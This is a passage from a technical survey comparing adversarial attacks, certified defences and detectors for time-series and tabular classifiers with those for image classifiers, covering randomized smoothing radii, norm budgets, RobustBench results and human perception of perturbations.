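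Longer inputs can also tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues point out for high-resolution images. Suppose a series repeats each of the 150 readings four times and the classifier averages the repeats. Averaging halves the noise, so σ can double to 1 while p stays at 0.9. The L2 radius doubles to 1.28, and the L-infinity radius over 600 steps is 1.28/√600, which is still 0.05. Low-dimensional inputs therefore have an advantage only when the longer input doesn't tolerate more noise.

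The implied radius is also a lower bound on robustness, and sometimes a very loose one. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing leaves a linear classifier's predictions unchanged and certifies the input's exact L2 distance to the decision boundary. For both 100-step classifiers above, that distance is 0.4, so the implied L-infinity radius is 0.04. This is the true radius for the classifier with equal weights, but the true radius for the one that uses a single step is 0.4. Because p is the same for both classifiers, p can't be used to tell them apart.

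Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that, whatever noise it uses, a smoothing method that uses only p cannot certify useful accuracy at L-infinity radii that shrink more slowly than 1/√d. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) derives related limits for particular kinds of noise. Methods can get around these limits by collecting more information. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also uses the gradient of the smoothed classifier, which shows whether the classifier's sensitivity is concentrated or spread, and obtains L2 radii at least as large as the standard ones.

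### Laplace and uniform noise for L1

The Gaussian radius of 0.64 also holds under L1, since the L2 size of a change never exceeds its L1 size. Other noise can do better. Yang and colleagues give a general rule for noise that is independent across entries, symmetric and suitably shaped (the logarithm of its density must be concave). The L1 radius is the value that the noise on one entry stays below with probability p. The rule reproduces bounds that Teng and colleagues and Lee and colleagues had published in 2019:

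- Laplace noise with scale b, whose density falls off as e^(−|x|/b): R = b · ln(1 / (2(1 − p)))
- Uniform noise between −λ and λ: R = λ(2p − 1)

The next table compares the L1 radii when all three kinds of noise have a standard deviation of 0.5, so that b = 0.35 and λ = 0.87.

| Noise | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.08 | 0.57 | 1.38 |
| Gaussian | 0.13 | 0.64 | 1.16 |
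| Uniform | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius for uncertain predictions and the smallest for very confident ones, where its radius can never exceed λ. It still did better in practice on CIFAR-10, where Yang and colleagues certified 59% of test images as correct at an L1 radius of 1, compared with 39% for Laplace noise. At a radius of 4, the figures were 18% and 3%. They chose the best noise level for each radius, so a larger λ could offset the limit on uniform noise.

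When a table is min-max scaled, an altered record with a value outside 0 to 1 is easy to reject, so the robustness proof need not cover it. *Improving L1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* uses this to enlarge L1 certificates without changing the classifier or the noise. The paper is about images, but the argument applies to any data with a fixed range.

### Certificates for time series

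Gaussian smoothing works on time series without modification. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) applies it to classifiers and uses a self-ensemble to improve the result. Earlier researchers smoothed forecasting models, and in 2022 Belkhouja and Doppa combined smoothing with statistical features of the series.

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applies a Wasserstein robustness certificate developed for images to time series. The method represents a perturbation as a list of the amounts moved between neighbouring positions. The L1 norm of this list is used in place of the Wasserstein distance, so an L1 certificate on the list becomes a Wasserstein certificate on the series. The paper uses the method to defend against the attack it proposes.

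L2 protection is harder to carry over to dynamic time warping (DTW), because a slight delay can change a series a lot in L2 but hardly at all in DTW distance. In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) claim the first DTW certificate. It applies to anomaly detectors, and they leave classification to future work. They smooth the detector with Gaussian noise to get a certified L2 radius, then draw an envelope around the series from the highest and lowest readings within a few steps of each point. The DTW distance between the original and altered series is at least the L2 distance from the altered series to this envelope.

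Let Δᵢ be the larger gap between reading i and the two edges of its envelope, R the square root of the sum of the squared gaps, and M the largest gap. Their certified DTW radius is zero if r is at most R, and otherwise

√(M² + r² − R²) − M

A steep curve therefore gets no certificate. If a heartbeat rises by two standard deviations within the envelope's window, R is at least 2, well above an r of 0.64.

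The formula appears to overstate the radius for smoother series. For example, if 50 readings alternate between 0 and 0.05, every gap is 0.05, so R is 0.35, and with r = 0.64 the formula gives 0.49. Suppose an attacker replaces each 0 with 0.091 and each 0.05 with −0.041. DTW can shift the altered series by one step to match highs with highs, so the DTW distance is only about 0.31, which is inside the formula's radius. But the L2 size of the change is 0.643, just outside the radius that smoothing guarantees. The formula treats the change outside the envelope as if it fell on one reading, but an attacker can spread it over all of them. By the triangle inequality, a safe radius is r − R, or 0.29 here. This bound needs only an L2 certificate, so it would also work for a classifier.

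This correction would reduce the reported radii but not the share of inputs with a certificate, because both formulas are positive whenever r exceeds R. With σ = 0.5, that share ranged from 11% to almost 100% across eight datasets and three detectors. A detector with a high share can still be almost useless. On credit-card data, one detector had certificates for 99.86% of inputs, but its F1 score fell from 0.192 to 0.003.

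Liu and colleagues also attacked one detector with a DTW budget of 1. On one dataset, its F1 score was 0.084 without a defence, 0.761 with ordinary L2 smoothing and 0.948 with their method. The certificate cannot explain the improvement from 0.761 to 0.948, because computing a radius does not change any prediction. The improvement more likely comes from their detector's design, which removes some of the noise before scoring and uses the median score.

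### Certificates for categorical features

Gaussian noise is poorly suited to one-hot categories. Changing one category to another has an L2 size of 1.41, so a certificate with a radius of 0.64 does not cover even one such change. In the one-hot columns, it covers only fractional changes, which cannot occur in valid data.

An L0 certificate fits better because it counts changed columns whatever their type or units. Yang and colleagues cite two such certificates from 2019, one by Levine and Feizi and one by Lee and colleagues, who improved their own certificate for decision trees. Hiding columns at random is one way to get an L0 certificate. Suppose a model sees only five of a record's 20 columns at a time, chosen at random, and 80% of the possible choices lead to "repay". An attacker who changes one column affects the quarter of choices that include it, so at least 55% still lead to "repay".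 Changing two columns affects about 45% of choices, which could leave only 35%, so the certificate covers one change but not two.

That one change can be of any size, from a different marital status to an income ten times higher, so the guarantee also covers changes that should alter the decision. The model also has to classify every applicant using only a quarter of the form.

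## How do these results compare with those for images?

Most of the attacks and defences described so far were first developed for image classifiers. Image researchers often test on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, and let an L-infinity attacker change each value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the range. He and colleagues let L-infinity attacks on tabular data change each feature by up to 30% of its range. The two budgets are almost the same size under L2, although the tabular budget allows a change about ten times as large to each value.

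### The budgets on one scale

If each of d entries can change by up to ε, the L2 distance can reach ε√d and the L1 distance can reach εd.

| Data | Entries | Budget per entry | Largest L2 | Largest L1 | Budget in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image, 0 to 1 | 3,072 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96 | about 0.16 |
| Table row, min-max scaled | 30 | 0.3 | 1.64 | 9 | at least 0.6 |
| Series, z-normalised | 500 | 0.1 | 2.24 | 50 | 0.1 |

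The image attacker has more than ten times the total deviation of the table attacker, spread over a hundred times as many entries. An L2 attacker with the same distances could instead concentrate the change in a few entries. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, for an L2 distance of √3, or about 1.73. In the table row, an L2 distance of 1.64 is enough to move two columns from one end of their range to the other.

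The series is in units of its own standard deviation, so its L2 distance of 2.24 cannot be compared directly with the other two. The ratio of the perturbation's L2 norm to that of the series is more useful. A z-normalised series of n steps has an L2 norm of √n, and the perturbation has an L2 norm of at most 0.1√n, so the ratio is at most 0.1 at any length.

The last column gives each budget in standard deviations of the data. For CIFAR-10, figures from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues equate 0.5% of the pixel range with about 0.025 standard deviations, so 8/255 is about 0.16. A tabular feature that runs from 0 to 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a change of 0.3 is at least 0.6 standard deviations. If the feature has a few extreme values and a standard deviation of 0.05, the same change is 6 standard deviations. By this measure, the usual budget for time series is somewhat smaller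 than the image budget, and the usual budget for tables is nearly four times the image budget or more.

On data scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can set every entry to 0.5, which turns every image into the same grey square and makes all table rows identical. No classifier can then do better than one that always gives the same answer. He, Stevens and colleagues gave FGSM a budget of 0.5 in their comparison with the VAE attack. If they had scaled their columns from 0 to 1, a perfect attack within that budget would have defeated any model.

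### Where image robustness stands

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended image models by robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It lowers a model's score when someone finds a more effective attack. The L2 and ImageNet results in the table come from *VanillaBench*, which surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Best robust accuracy | Same model, no attack |
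|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 73.7% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | L-infinity, 8/255 | 42.7% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% |

The L2 and ImageNet figures are probably slightly too high. Both are for networks that use MeanSparse, a step that developers add after adversarial training, and both were measured with AutoAttack alone. On the other two leaderboards, an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered its scores by two to three percentage points. On CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, its robust accuracy fell from 75.3% to 73.1%, which dropped it from first place.

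The higher L2 score does not mean that image models resist L2 attacks better, because the L2 budget is smaller. An L2 distance of 0.5 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values changes each by 0.009, less than a third of the L-infinity limit of 8/255. Defending against this smaller budget also reduces ordinary accuracy less. *VanillaBench* estimates that CIFAR-10 models lose an average of 3.5 percentage points when defended against L2 attacks and 7.6 when defended against L-infinity attacks, compared with undefended models of the same or similar architecture.

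RobustBench has no L1 leaderboard, as it began with L-infinity and L2 because researchers had studied them most. The nearest L1 equivalent is Croce and Hein's 2021 test, in which the best CIFAR-10 model kept 61.3% accuracy against their white-box attack at an L1 budget of 12. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a "multi-norm worst-case gap" that averages 23.5 percentage points across ten models from the L-infinity leaderboard. The name suggests that this is the accuracy models lose when the attacker can choose the norm. If so, image models' protection under one norm still carries over poorly to others.

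Progress on the main image leaderboard has slowed. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, an undefended network's accuracy falls from 94.8% to 0%. Accuracy under attack is 44.0% for a network trained with the original 2017 PGD method, 65.9% for the best model from 2020, and 71.1% for the best from 2023. The current leader and the newest model that *VanillaBench* found there both date from 2024. Researchers still use the 8/255 budget to compare training methods that need less compute. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.5% for a small network. The same training method failed in half of its runs without the paper's safeguard.

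Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) present the leading model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted curves that predict robustness from network size, data quantity and data quality. The curves predict that robustness levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they estimate as 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the graphics processors then in use.

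### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

An undefended ResNet kept 95% accuracy on the synthetic_control series under PGD. The best CIFAR-10 model keeps 74% under AutoAttack, and TabPFNv2 kept 9% on credit records under CAA. These figures come from different attacks, models and datasets, so they do not show that time-series classifiers are more robust than image classifiers, or that image classifiers are more robust than tabular ones.

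The image model is the best of about a hundred, nearly all of which had some defence and most of which were trained against this kind of attack. The other two models had no defence, and an undefended image network scores zero. The number of classes also affects the score. A model that always gives the same answer has a robust accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10 and 50% on a balanced table with two classes. If the study counts only one class, as TabularBench does, that model scores 100% if it always predicts the counted class and 0% if it always predicts the other. For images, the best score at the same budget is 73.7% with 10 classes and 42.7% with 100.

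Changing the budget has a similarly large effect. One network in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) keeps 58.0% accuracy at 8/255 and 26.6% at 16/255. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network trained with PGD keeps 47% at 8/255 and 11% at 32/255. A budget of 32/255 is about 0.125, less than half of the 0.3 that He and colleagues allowed on tabular data.

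The attacks also differ in strength. Each model on the image leaderboard was tested with four attacks, and some were also tested with a fifth designed for them. The ResNet's 95% comes from PGD alone, and on tabular data, longer searches found successful attacks on some models that had seemed robust. Tabular data also has stricter rules on valid inputs. Almost any set of pixel values is a valid image, but CAA has to discard every altered loan record whose columns are inconsistent with each other. A tabular classifier can therefore look robust because valid changes are rare or because the search ended too early.

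### What people notice

Goodfellow and colleagues justified the L-infinity norm on the grounds that 8-bit images cannot represent differences smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* calls this choice of norm "reasonable but arbitrary" and notes that people also respond to how many pixels change. The precision argument does not cover the customary budget of 8/255, because whether people overlook a change that large depends on human vision.

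*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. In half of those 27, researchers chose the norms because other papers had used them, and in a fifth they assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception. The rest gave no justification.

An early exception was a 2018 experiment by Sharif and colleagues, who tested people on L0, L2 and L-infinity changes. Bartoldson and colleagues cite it among the work that criticises norms as a measure of visual similarity. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* tested people on smaller changes and assessed more measures. It cautions against pixel norms, structural similarity, distances inside a neural network and the Wasserstein (earth mover's) distance, which Wessell used on heartbeats. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*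 (2019) also found norms unsuitable when it compared them with viewers' ratings, but it recommends replacing them with image-quality measures. The size of the changes may partly explain why the two papers disagree about replacements, since a measure can rank obvious distortions correctly and still fail on faint ones.

*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) explains why norms are poor measures of how different two images look. A slight rotation is almost invisible but has a large norm because it changes many pixel values. Removing a few important edges can change what a person sees while the norm stays small. Similarly, a short delay in a time series is a large change in L2 that a viewer may not notice. Tables have no equivalent, because moving every value one column to the right produces nonsense.

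Even a budget of 8/255 can change what an image shows. Three members of Bartoldson's team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the leading network had misclassified. The team counted an image as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence, and 727 images failed this test. In 39% of those, most of the human labellers made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had created a recognisable object of the wrong class. Excluding all 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

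On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 images correctly. If they had also correctly labelled every image the network got right, their accuracy over the full test set would be about 90%, close to where the fitted curves flatten. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the remaining 10% to invalid images, but this seems too strong because people also mislabelled between 11% and 15% of the original versions of these images. Roughly a third of their mistakes might therefore have happened without an attack. Three people from the research team are also a small and unrepresentative sample.

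Bartoldson and colleagues also cite experiments in which people were more easily fooled when the attacked network was itself robust. This makes sense, because an attack on such a network has to change features that people use too. Better defences for time series and tables could have the same effect, so researchers testing those defences should check whether the original labels are still correct for the altered inputs.

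The same numerical change looks different in an image than in a time-series plot. In an image, a 3% change makes one pixel among thousands slightly lighter or darker, and viewers look at the object rather than at single pixels. If a plot 6 centimetres tall covers six standard deviations, a change of 0.1 standard deviations moves the line by 1 millimetre, and a change that alternates up and down adds jumps of 2 millimetres between neighbouring readings. Those jumps would stand out on a smooth heartbeat, although the readers in Wessell's study, who never saw the originals, could not reliably tell altered heartbeats from natural ones.

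Someone reading a table row sees the exact numbers but can't tell that one has been changed without something to compare it with. If ages run from 20 to 70, a budget of 0.3 can turn a 35-year-old into a 50-year-old, which is just as ordinary an age. A loan officer would notice the change only by checking the applicant's documents or finding another column that contradicts it. Outlier rates, the usual substitute for human judgement on tables, can't establish whether someone has changed a row because they measure only how unusual it is.

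### What happened to image detectors

A program might catch a perturbation that people miss. In *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2024) tested two well-known detectors on CIFAR-10 images altered by twelve attacks. MagNet reconstructs each image with a network trained on normal images and raises an alarm if the reconstruction differs too much from the input. Feature squeezing simplifies the image and raises an alarm if the classifier's prediction changes too much. The researchers set both detectors to flag about 2% of normal images. The table gives the share of altered images that each detector flagged for six of the attacks.

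| Attack | MagNet | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99% | 100% |
| C and W | 73% | 78% |
| BIM | 63% | 65% |
| Elastic net | 10% | 2% |
| FGSM | 6% | 4% |
| DeepFool | 3% | 4% |

Against DeepFool, both detectors did little better than flagging images at random. They were nearly perfect against PGD, so testing only that attack would have been misleading. However, PGD's perturbation budget went up to 10, which permits any image when pixels run from 0 to 1, while BIM's stopped at 0.1. This probably explains most of the difference in results between PGD and BIM, which search in almost the same way.

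Whether the detectors catch an image depends on more than the size of the perturbation. One FGSM image with a total deviation of 91.9 evaded both detectors, while feature squeezing detected an image with a total deviation of only 3.0, made by an attack that targets the most influential pixels. Puccetti and colleagues tried to predict detection from four norms and eight measures of image quality. A predictor trained on one attack often failed on another, and they conclude that leaving any attack out of a test is risky.

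None of the twelve attacks tried to avoid the detectors. An attacker who knows the detector can add a third term to the C and W objective:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · h(x + δ) + k · max(D(x + δ) − t, 0)

D is the detector's score, t is its alarm threshold and k sets how heavily the search penalises an alarm. The new term is zero when the detector raises no alarm. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner published one paper on bypassing ten detection methods and another showing that MagNet was not robust either. Detectors that had worked against existing attacks failed once the attacker took them into account.

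Defences without a detector have the same problem on a smaller scale. One network on the image leaderboard has a component based on a differential equation. It kept 71.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, but attacks transferred from the ordinary network it was built on reduced its accuracy to 64.2%.

The detection rates for time series and the outlier rates for tables are therefore likely to be lower against an attacker who knows about the test. For a linear classifier, the dual-norm formula shows how to get past the outlier test. The smallest change that reaches the decision boundary, measured by Mahalanobis distance, is

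m / √(wVwᵀ)

where V is the covariance matrix of the data. The denominator is the standard deviation of the classifier's score across all records. An applicant whose score is 0.8 standard deviations from the boundary can therefore reach it with a change of Mahalanobis size 0.8. With 30 normally distributed columns, a typical record is about 5.4 from the average record, and the test raises an alarm above about 6.6. The altered record is at most 5.4 + 0.8 = 6.2 from the average, so the test doesn't flag it. To make this change, the attacker moves the features in proportion to Vw, which respects the usual relationships between columns. FGSM ignores those relationships, which helps explain why the test caught so many of its records.

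### Which methods carry over?

The norms, the conversions between them, the dual-norm formula and the robust-accuracy curve apply to any list of numbers, but most methods built on them need some adjustment for time-series and tabular data.

| Method from image research | Time series | Numerical columns | Categories and linked columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, C and W | Works if the attack includes the normalisation step | Works with limits on each column | Needs penalties and repairs |
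| AutoAttack | Needs another loss if there are two classes | Needs another loss if there are two classes | Also needs the table's rules |
| Adversarial training | Works | Works | Needs an attack that obeys the rules |
| Gaussian smoothing | Works for L2 | Works if the noise suits every column | Fails to cover a change of category |
| 8/255 as a standard budget | Fails | Fails | Fails |

For tree ensembles, random search, label-only attacks and integer programming replace the gradient attacks in the first two rows.

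The training method behind the best image results may be harder to transfer to tabular and time-series data than the attacks are. The leading CIFAR-10 model trained on 300 million synthetic images, and Bartoldson and colleagues found that better synthetic images made networks more robust. A generator must learn from enough real examples to produce good synthetic data. A table such as German Credit has 1,000 rows, and many time-series datasets are smaller. On the larger tables in TabularBench, synthetic rows helped some models and hurt others.
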